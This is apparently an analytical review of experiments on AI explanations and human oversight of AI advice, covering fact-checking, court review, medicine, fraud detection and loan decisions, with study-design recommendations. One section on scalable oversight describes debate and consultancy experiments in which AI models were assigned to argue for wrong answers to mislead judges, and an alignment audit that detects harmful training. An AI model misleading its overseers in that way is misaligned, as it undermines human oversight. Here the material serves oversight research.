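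The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and people recruited through Prolific were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked without anyone seeing the AI's output, because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

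Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could still help people on the sentences it found hardest. They randomly divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. These are five of the ten:

| Raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | p, compared with unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | .61 |
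| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | .023 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | above .22 |
| Two full outputs for opposite verdicts ("debate") | 64.9% | .37 |

Only search results with quotations produced a significant gain, but the study could easily have missed gains in the other groups. Standard errors were about 0.14 on the log-odds scale, so each comparison had 80% power only for a gain of at least about 8 points, from 67% to 75%. Among the groups that saw reasoning, verdicts or confidence, the interval for the largest gain reaches nearly 9 points. The group with quotations did not differ significantly from most of these groups, so the data do not establish that adding the AI's reasoning removes the benefit.

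The 6-point gain is uncertain because Jain and colleagues report no correction for comparing nine groups with one baseline. If none of the nine kinds of help had an effect, there would still be about a 27% chance that at least one looked significant. Correcting for the nine comparisons raises the p-value from .023 to about .14.

Their finding on over-reliance is much stronger. When the AI's verdict was wrong, seeing it with the reasoning and quotations lowered raters' accuracy by an estimated amount equivalent to a fall from 61% to about 42% (p < .001), which would remain significant after any usual correction. When the verdict was right, the same display raised accuracy from 71% to 86%. The two effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right on only three in five of these sentences. It was wrong on about 110 of the 280 sentences, compared with three, six or eight wrong items in the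 experiments on loans, emails and reviews, so the result depends much less on which items the researchers chose.

Quotations made no significant difference in two later comparisons. When raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, those with quotations scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9% (p = .35). By the final round, the raters were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen to 74.1%. The estimated gain from quotations in that round was roughly 2 points. Together, the two comparisons suggest a gain of about 2.5 points (interval −1 to 6). This is a fairer estimate than the original 6 points, because the researchers had singled out quotations as the best of nine. In the final round, the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = .004).

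Practice also complicates the paper's main result, that the AI combined with people assisted by quotations reached 91.3%, and the AI combined with unaided people reached 89.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while the assisted ratings came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. When the researchers collected both at the same time in the final round, the figures were 90.5% with assistance and 90.3% without.

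### Default judgments in debt cases

When a company sues a person over a debt and the person does not respond, a court can rule for the company without a hearing. Staff first check that the company's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for this check. The assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each of seven requirements and links its reasons to passages in the case files, which average 55 pages.

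The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from 88.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 5.3 points (p = .0001). The 6.0% improvement in the paper's summary is the relative gain. Time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or about a minute and a half per case. Both results look robust to clustering. If each student reviewed 12 cases, the accuracy result would stay significant unless the ICC exceeded about 0.27. It is unclear why the analysis has only 408 reviews, 204 per group, when 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792.

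Accuracy is a poor measure of this task, however, because few requirements were defective. The 204 reviews in each group covered 1,428 requirements, of which 89 were not satisfied. The paper's rounded figures are enough to reconstruct the kinds of mistake, and to compare the students with an imaginary reviewer who approves everything:

| | Unaided | With assistant | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
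| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 | 75 | 0 |
| Sound requirements rejected, of 1,339 | about 144 | about 76 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% | 93.8% |

The assisted students were no more accurate than someone who never opened a file, but they were more useful because they caught 75 defects. Nearly 90% of their improvement over unaided students came from raising fewer false alarms, which saves staff time and spares companies needless corrections. The evidence that assistance reduces missed defects is weaker. Assisted students caught eight more defects, a gain of 9 percentage points with an interval from about −3 to 21, and six of the eight concerned a single requirement, that the amount requested match the original complaint. Missed defects can cost a debtor part of their wages, and they are the court's main problem. In a sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with major defects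 that should have prevented judgment, and the court had granted all six.

The assistant alone was right on about 92.7% of requirements, one percentage point less than the students who used it. That difference was not significant, so the experiment is good evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

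### A hidden text in place of missing expertise

Experiments on oversight need substitutes for conditions that researchers can't easily create. Hiding a story from the judge is an easy way to give the debaters superior knowledge. But the judge could close this gap by reading the story, whereas a person without the training to follow a proof gains little from reading the whole proof. Real expertise also includes skill at reasoning, which Michael and colleagues list among the differences their experiment did not test.

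Verified quotations make the hidden-text task easier, but they may not be available in other oversight tasks. A judge who doubts a debater's claim can ask for the sentence in the story and trust that it is genuine. Someone overseeing a forecast or a novel scientific argument may have no such text to check. A time limit is also an unreliable way to keep people from answering without help. In Bowman and colleagues' study, one fast reader answered 89% of the story questions unaided.

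Reviewing earlier work with both human and AI judges, Jain and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, and gives little benefit otherwise. Their own debate condition fits that pattern, since raters could search the web themselves and gained nothing from seeing two opposing cases. But it was a weak test of debate, because the AI had not been trained to argue for both verdicts and raters saw twice as much text as in any other group.

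### Planted errors in place of natural ones

Natural errors are scarce when the AI is good, as the 89 defects in the court study illustrate. Researchers can plant as many as they need, by inserting bugs into code or by assigning someone to defend a wrong answer, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, because its assigned falsehoods were clumsy enough to recognize. Human consultants defending wrong answers fooled judges 40% of the time. A natural error involves no pretense, so it may look just like the model's correct answers.

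Some of the evidence is encouraging. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, including both naturally occurring flaws and those that writers had added to mislead.

Frequency matters as well as type. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a worst case, which Michael and colleagues chose deliberately. Judges were right about 60% of the time with human consultants who argued for the wrong answer, and the overall figure of 74% implies about 88% with those who argued for the right one. If consultants were right on a share a of the questions, and judges behaved the same way, accuracy would be:

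accuracy = 0.88a + 0.60(1 − a)

This exceeds the 84% that judges reached in debates once a is above about 0.86. On that assumption, judges would be no more accurate with debate than with an adviser who is right nine times out of ten. Judges would probably trust a reliable adviser more, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong. An experiment with frequent errors therefore precisely estimates how well people catch them, but its overall accuracy does not predict accuracy where errors are rare.

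### AI judges in place of people

A language model can judge thousands of debates overnight for less than the cost of a few human judges. Khan and colleagues used both kinds of judge and found that debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for people. Both gains were 28 points, which is encouraging for researchers who only want to know whether debate helps. But this is a single comparison, and people were 12 points more accurate than AI judges both with and without debate. As with proxy tasks, the useful test would be whether AI judges rank many forms of assistance in the same order as people do.

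There are reasons to expect AI judges to perform differently from human judges. An AI judge reads every word, while a person facing a long debate may skim it or give up. In about a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round. An AI judge may also know the answer already. The QuALITY stories in Michael and colleagues' experiment are free online, and the researchers warn that a language model has probably seen them in training. Hiding the text from an AI judge may therefore not ensure that it knows less than the debaters.

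A large number of answers can also mislead. Collecting a thousand verdicts from one model is like collecting a thousand from one person. The confidence interval around their average is very narrow, but it applies only to that model with that prompt.

One example is the alignment audit by Guo and colleagues, a check for whether a model has picked up a harmful tendency in training. The researchers trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. Auditors saw a prompt and the text that one of the models had generated, and had to decide which kind of comments that model was trained on. Some auditors also saw an explanation made up of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that can often be described in words.

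No people took part. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the auditors, although the paper calls their answers human decisions. One or two features made no detectable difference to the simulated auditor's accuracy. Three features raised it by 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4 points (95% interval 3 to 5). Guo and colleagues calculated that three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use, so the simulated auditor left most of it unused.

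Qwen3-14B had also written the feature descriptions it read. Those descriptions might be vaguer to a human auditor than to the model, or a human might recognise signs of toxic training that the model missed.

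## Do results from experiments hold where the work is done?

An explanation that improves decisions in an experiment may not improve a loan officer's decisions at a bank. Loan officers know more about loans than online volunteers do, and they have more to lose from a mistake. They work through a queue of cases, sometimes with information the AI lacks. The AI may also be wrong far less often than in the experiment, and the officers may use it for months. Any of these differences could change the effect of an explanation. The effect of the AI's error rate is the easiest to calculate.

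### How often the AI is wrong

In the meal decisions that Buçinca and colleagues studied, examples beat ingredient lists by 63% to 48% when the AI was wrong and trailed by 78% to 81% when it was right, though the second difference was not significant. Taking both differences at face value, and writing e for the share of items the AI gets wrong:

advantage of examples = 15e − 3(1 − e) = 18e − 3 percentage points

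| AI error rate | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with lists | Advantage of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 74.3% | 72.8% | +1.5 points |
| 17% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 0 |
| 10% | 76.5% | 77.7% | −1.2 points |
| 2% | 77.7% | 80.3% | −2.6 points |

A designer who chose examples because they won the experiment would make decisions slightly worse with an AI that errs 2% of the time.

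The break-even error rate of about 17% is very uncertain because it depends on the 3-point loss. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for that loss would run from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The break-even error rate could then be as high as 34%, or examples could be better at every error rate. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. At an error rate of 2%, examples would still be better if accepting wrong advice did more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

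An experiment in which the AI is rarely wrong can also favour explanations that make people trust it more. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to judge whether moles in 12 photographs were cancerous, with help from an AI that was wrong on two. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as written reasons from the language model GPT-4V. When the AI was right, its help raised accuracy by 13.4 points with written reasons and 8.6 without. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with written reasons and 14.6 without.

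Written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the experiment, and would rise by 4.6 points if people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 2% of the time. Written reasons would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than about 42% of photographs. However, people would still miss more of the AI's mistakes with written reasons than without them, and some of those mistakes could involve cancer.

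### Attention when errors are rare

These calculations assume that people respond to a wrong recommendation in the same way however rare it is, but research on visual search suggests that they don't. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a laboratory version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

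If making wrong advice rarer halved the share of it that people caught in the meal task, the gap between examples and lists would shrink from 15 points to 7.5. Examples would then do better than lists only at error rates above 29%, instead of 17%. But searching for a tool differs from checking advice, and a person who has learned that an AI is nearly always right has a good reason to check it less.

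A direct test would randomly assign people to AI systems with different error rates and compare their responses to the same wrong recommendations. It would need many judgments, because wrong recommendations are rare when the error rate is low. If 100 people each judged 100 items, they would produce 2,500 responses to wrong recommendations at an error rate of 25%, but only 200 at 2%. Most experiments avoid this problem by making errors common, which may also teach participants to be suspicious.

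### Doctors and misleading explanations

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the doctors and that they did best when given the AI's prediction without an explanation.

Comparing the doctors with lay people does not isolate the effect of expertise, because the doctors had a much harder task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. Xu and colleagues caution against comparing the two experiments directly. Only about 38 doctors saw each kind of help, too few to rank the explanations reliably.

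Expertise gave clinicians little protection against a biased AI model in an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, some of which came from a deliberately biased model. Explanations of the predictions were meant to expose the bias by showing that the model had focused on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness.

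| Change from 73% baseline accuracy | Predictions only (231 people) | Predictions and explanations (226 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice the misplaced focus, and concluded that the explanations seemed to have no effect on over-reliance. The experiment cannot rule out a small effect, because groups of this size have 80% power only for effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or larger. The loss was 2.2 points smaller with explanations. But clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points, so the explanations were clearly not an adequate safeguard, although regulatory guidance had suggested that they could reduce such harm.

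Other medical experiments have found little benefit from explanations. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays, some with one of three types of explanation and some with none, and found that written explanations led to over-reliance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and because everyone saw the heatmaps last, practice might account for it.

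### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results with professionals. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap.

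The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed.

| | Factory workers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, score only | 88.6% | 79.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, score and heatmap | 96.3% | 83.8% |
| Gain (95% interval) | 7.7 points (3.3 to 12.0) | 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) |
| Gain in standard deviations | about 1.0 | about 0.5 |
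| Right predictions followed, without and with heatmap | 93.5%, 98.6% | 72.4%, 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled, without and with heatmap | 86.4%, 96.9% | 57.7%, 50.8% |

Both gains are several times Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09 standard deviations. Small samples may have inflated them, since the experiments had 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. But the heatmaps could plausibly have helped the factory workers, who had a picture of a faultless board beside each image. A heatmap that marked the suspected defect showed them where to compare the two. They could check the marked spot immediately, and took about five seconds an image, no longer than workers without heatmaps.

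Heatmaps helped radiologists in a different way, only by reducing false alarms. Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions, but the reported averages imply that radiologists wrongly flagged about 32% of clear X-rays without heatmaps and 23% with them. Those with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, which suggests that the heatmaps made them more willing to agree with it in general.

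The evidence on wrong predictions is weak in both experiments. The AI's reported detection and accuracy rates imply that it misclassified only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. If items vary as much as assumed earlier, a test with five images could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 19 points.

Senoner and colleagues also gave the factory task to non-experts on Mechanical Turk, who gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps. The factory workers gained 1.4 points more, a difference well within the margin of error, so an online experiment would have led Siemens to much the same conclusion. But even the factory workers judged the images in a single timed session, and 14% of the images showed defects, more than they would see on the job.

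Explanations may also help professionals decide when to hand over a task to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance professionals predicted loan repayments. For each case, they could make the prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI without seeing its answer. Some had first studied charts of how the AI generally used each feature.

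People who saw the charts became better judges of their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own and made them less overconfident. An experiment that shows everyone the AI's answer would miss this benefit.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of mistakes

At work, some mistakes cost more than others. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts and past transactions from an online retailer. The analysts could approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that approving a fraudulent transaction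 cost three times its value, and rejecting a legitimate one cost 0.8 times its value.

Each row in this table covers about 500 transactions, except the third, which covers three explanation methods with about 500 transactions each. All three methods list the features that influenced the score.

| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
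| Data and AI score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

The AI score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because they mainly improved by blocking fewer legitimate customers, a less expensive mistake than approving fraud. Accuracy was also a poor measure, as in the debt cases, because only about 15% of the transactions were fraudulent.

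Real explanations did not detectably improve accuracy over the score alone or the two placebo versions. They slowed the analysts by about 12 seconds on average. Practice cannot explain the delay, because the analysts saw the explanations after the score alone and should have been getting faster. The finding on accuracy is less certain, because the 95% interval for the effect of explanations would extend about 4 points in either direction even if each transaction counted as independent.

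An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts and retailer, had nearly the opposite result. The score lowered accuracy, and explanations restored much of the loss. Half of the transactions were fraudulent, and analysts could not pass on difficult cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the reversal to their more realistic design. That is plausible, but they changed several features at once and the analysts had more experience by then, so we cannot tell from the comparison which change mattered.

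### Workload and private information

A busy person who reads an explanation has less time for other things, possibly including checking the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked while deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a shift plan. When explanations were shown, people looked more at them and less at the plan. They valued the explanations, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly. The paper concludes that reading the explanation had partly replaced checking the plan. Eye movements alone can't prove that, since a good explanation might also make a shorter look at the plan sufficient.

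Workers often have information that the AI lacks. For example, a loan officer may have heard that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. In principle, an explanation could help the officer combine this information with the AI's recommendation by showing that the recommendation was based only on the applicant's current salary. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this kind of situation with 752 people on Prolific. Participants judged candidates using three features, and the researchers told them that the AI had access to only two. They decided once on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, with or without its reasoning.

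Showing people the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it but led them to rely less on the feature that only they could see. A detailed argument about the other two features may have made the third seem less important. The task was artificial, and an officer with years of experience might rely more on private knowledge. Still, most experiments cannot detect this harm because they give the person and the AI the same information.

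### Months of exposure

People's response to an AI system can change as they use it. They may learn which recommendations to doubt, or stop reading them carefully. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of them (19%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted after the assistance ended. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to find and classify the trials. Wang checked its work by hand and corrected 36 of the classifications on exposure, so the count of 51 may be slightly off.

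They define four effects, each comparing people with different histories at the same moment. In an invented example, loan officers are judging their 500th application, and those who have never had AI help get 70% right.

| Effect | Comparison at the 500th application | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Help for the first time (76%) against never any help (70%) | +6 points |
| Habituation | Help all along (68%) against help for the first time (76%) | −8 points |
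| Global | Help all along (68%) against never any help (70%) | −2 points |
| Skilling | Help until now, then none (65%) against never any help (70%) | −5 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-session experiment would measure something close to the immediate gain of 6 points, and the bank would adopt the system. After 500 applications, its officers would be making worse decisions than if the bank had never adopted it. Withdrawing the system would not immediately fix this, because the officers' own skills would have declined. The same definitions apply to explanations if "help" means an explanation and the comparison is with advice alone.

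Habituation can also be beneficial. If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect is positive, people need time to learn how to use the system, and training might shorten that time. The skilling effect could also be positive or negative, and one study suggests it may be negative. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

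In many trials, researchers randomly decide, case by case, whether to show the AI's recommendation. Participants then see the advice less often than they would at work, which biases the result. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and its advice raises people's agreement with it by 5 points at first and by 25 points after long use. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model, always showing the advice would eventually raise accuracy by 20 points, but a trial that showed it on half the cases would find a gain of only 12 points. If people instead grew tired of the AI's mistakes and began to ignore it, the trial would overstate the benefit.

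Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design that avoids the bias. Some people have help throughout, some never have it, some gain it at a randomly chosen time, and some lose it at a randomly chosen time. At any moment, the researcher can compare new users with experienced ones, and former users with people who never had help.

This design has less power because each comparison uses only some of the participants. With five periods there are ten schedules, so 200 people would make groups of 20. Estimating the immediate effect in the third period would mean comparing the 20 people who had just started getting help with the 60 who had not yet had any. That comparison has 80% power only for effects of about 0.72 standard deviations or more, whereas two groups of 100 could detect an effect of 0.40 with the same power.

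Wang and Baiocchi simulated the trade-off for people who gradually come to agree with the AI more. If exposure eventually raised agreement by 20 points, the staggered design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to estimate the average global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. It needed about 833 if exposure raised agreement by 10 points, and about 3,678 for 5 points. Most trials have fewer than 175 decision-makers, so case-by-case randomisation, though biased, would often come closer to the true global effect. It still could not separate the immediate effect from habituation without further assumptions.

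### Trials during real work

Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 68 took place in real work settings. Field trials that isolate the effect of the explanation are much rarer. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both randomised explanations during professionals' ordinary work and measured whether their decisions were right.

Two recent trials come close to testing explanations in real use. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with the French public employment service. The second experiment, with 30,973 job seekers, varied how the service explained its job recommendations. However, the paper's main results concern the algorithms that chose the jobs, and the outcomes measured were responses such as clicks and applications. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in Utah of a risk score for judges deciding whether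 to release people awaiting trial. That design can show whether the score helps, but not whether explaining it helps.

The Utah trial follows an earlier one in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed risk scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. The preliminary analysis covered 1,891 cases.

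| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without having to pay bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Failed to appear in court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

Imai and colleagues concluded that the printout had little overall effect. The intervals for the first and last rows extend about 4 points either side of the difference, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible. The judge had information that the algorithm lacked, including a police account of the arrest and sometimes the defence lawyer's description of the person's job and family. This may be one reason the scores had so little effect.

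### Smaller effects, or different ones?

Explanations had very different effects in the experiments with professionals. Heatmaps helped factory workers by far more than the pooled average, while explanations gave fraud analysts no detectable benefit and slowed them down. Designers therefore can't adjust for realistic settings by discounting laboratory results by some fixed amount. The kind of explanation, and whether people could quickly check it against the case, may matter more than whether the participants were professionals. But these experiments also differed in their tasks, AI systems and measures, so they don't establish this. Giving the same task to workers and volunteers, as Senoner and colleagues did, is a much better test, but few researchers have done it.

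Field trials cannot easily settle this question either, partly because they involve few decision-makers. The Wisconsin results come from nearly 1,900 cases but describe the behaviour of one judge. If the effect of explanations varied between loan officers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a trial with three officers could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than about 8 points, however many applications they judged. With 30 officers, the limit would be about 2.6 points.

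Outcomes can also take years to observe. The Wisconsin trial assigned cases for 30 months and planned to follow each for two years. The preliminary analysis had only one year of follow-up, for cases assigned in the first year.

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Suppose explanations made loan officers refuse another 100 applicants, of whom 40 would have defaulted and 60 would have repaid. If fewer than 40% of the other borrowers default, the bank's default rate would fall. The bank would see that improvement but would not know that it had turned away 60 people who would have repaid.

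Laboratory experiments with past loans include only loans that the bank approved, because only those have known outcomes. They leave out the applicants the bank refused, and explanations might affect decisions about those applicants differently.

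## What standards should a study meet?

Researchers can prevent most of the failures described so far before they recruit anyone. The standards below are in the order a researcher encounters them. The example is the bank's loan experiment, redesigned from the start.

### Choosing the question

A study needs a decision that its result could change. Without one, researchers tend to test explanations against every general criterion they can think of, as Jessica Hullman complains in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*. Suppose a bank has an AI that advises on applications and is deciding whether to add explanations. Building them would pay off if they led to at least 300 more correct decisions a year from 10,000 applications. The smallest effect of interest is then 3 percentage points, which the researcher sets before seeing any data.

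Participants also need a well-defined decision. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, participants must decide whether to book a flight. They first study past flights, with the AI's prediction and the outcome for each, and they know how the researcher will score their choices. The bank's researcher can do the same with 20 past applications, and should pay participants by the same scoring rule the analysis uses.

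The next step is a pilot with advice only, to check that people's accuracy leaves room for a 3-point gain. If it does not, the bank can stop there. A pilot with 40 people would cost $244 at $6.10 a person, the rate *Explanation Navigator* (2026) paid for a 15-minute online study of AI explanations.

### Choosing conditions and items

The main experiment has two large groups, one that sees only the AI's advice and one that also sees an explanation, because the bank wants to know how their results differ. Two smaller groups serve as checks: one works unaided, and the other, a placebo group, sees a list of randomly chosen features. The researcher also calculates the AI's own score, which requires no participants.

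The treatment and control groups should see screens that differ only in the explanation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a placeholder with the same layout, because a better screen could otherwise improve results by itself. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised AI-written scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer, used a more elaborate placebo, in which people used the same writing interface for an unrelated event, such as meeting a celebrity.

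The researcher draws 480 past loans at random from the bank's records, and each participant judges 24 of them. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of applications in normal use. If the researcher slightly oversampled its mistakes, to 25%, the pool would contain 120 wrong recommendations and each participant would see six. With a much higher share, the study would measure over-reliance more precisely, but participants might become suspicious. The researcher reports results separately for right and wrong advice, then weights them 80 to 20 to estimate accuracy at the bank.

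### Fixing the sample size and the plan

Researchers should choose the number of people by simulating the study with the smallest effect of interest. *Explanation Navigator* instead planned for a conventional "medium" effect across six conditions, which gave 53 people in each. Two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 standard deviations or more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests planning for 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better figure. At its significance threshold of 0.005, that requires 166 to 296 people per group. Even with 296 per group, a study using that threshold would have less than a 5% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, the pooled estimate for adding explanations to advice.

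Sample sizes in earlier studies are also a poor guide to how many participants a study needs. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) defends its sample of 100 partly on the grounds that the median user study at CHI had 20 participants.

Before collecting data, the researcher registers the plan in a public, time-stamped record. The plan names the main comparison, the rules for excluding people, the statistical model and the limits of ±3 points. Registration makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. *The As-If Machine* registered its hypotheses and a target of 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.23. It also labelled some analyses as exploratory in advance and listed later departures from the plan.

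### Analysing and reporting

The analysis treats both people and loans as samples and allows the explanation's effect to vary from loan to loan. The researcher then reports the difference in percentage points with its 95% interval and checks whether the 90% interval lies within ±3 points.

The conclusion should cover only the people and tasks in the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template in which authors must name the population, task, comparison, effect, interval and period. With an invented result, the bank's version might read: "Among online volunteers judging one bank's past loans in a single session, adding a list of features to the AI's advice changed accuracy by 1.4 points (95% interval −0.6 to 3.4), compared with advice alone."

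Finally, the researcher publishes the data with one row for each answer, recording the person, loan, condition, AI recommendation, decision and time. Other researchers can't check how the analysis handled clustering from averages alone. The same guidelines cite a large project that shows why such checks matter. In that project, 74% of reanalyses of social and behavioural studies reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original numbers. Answer-level data would also let other researchers estimate how much an explanation's effect varies between items. Planning a study depends on this figure more than any other, but papers seldom report it.

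### What the money buys

In a small version of this experiment, 100 people all judge the same 24 loans, and half of them see explanations. For 20 times the money, one team could recruit 2,000 people, or twenty teams could each run the small version and pool their data. The table assumes, as before, accuracy near 70%, an ICC of 0.1 and an effect that varies by 15 points between loans.

| | People | Payments to participants | Different loans | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | 95% margin of error |
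|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small study | 100 | $610 | 24 | 12.8 points | ±9.0 points |
| One large study | 2,000 | $12,200 | 480 | 2.9 points | ±2.0 points |
| Twenty teams, same 24 loans | 2,000 | $12,200 | 24 | 8.8 points | ±6.2 points |
| Twenty teams, 24 different loans each | 2,000 | $12,200 | 480 | 2.9 points | ±2.0 points |

Adding 150 unaided participants and 150 who get the placebo would cost another $1,830. The payment figures exclude platform fees and staff time. At ten minutes a loan, preparing 480 loans would take 80 hours, compared with four hours for 24.

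The small study could show that explanations have a very large effect, or that people misread the screen. It could not answer the bank's question because, whatever the data, its 90% interval would be too wide to fit within ±3 points. For over-reliance, it could reliably detect only a change of at least about 21 points, while the large study could detect a change of about 5 points.

The large study would have an 83% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. If explanations had no effect, it would have an 80% chance of showing that any effect was smaller than 3 points. A clear result would be less likely if the true gain were between 0 and 3 points. If it were 1.4 points, as Haag's estimate implies, the study would have a 28% chance of a significant result and a 46% chance of showing that the gain was too small to matter, so the bank might spend $12,200 and still be unsure.

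Twenty teams that all used the same 24 loans would waste most of their effort. If each team instead drew its own 24 from a shared bank of 480, together they would match the large study and could also learn whether the effect depends on the setting. If the effect varied between teams' participants and screens with a standard deviation of 2 points, the twenty teams could detect an average gain across settings of about 3.1 points. A single large study would need a gain of about 6.3 points to support the same general claim, and it could not measure the variation.

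### Sharing a protocol

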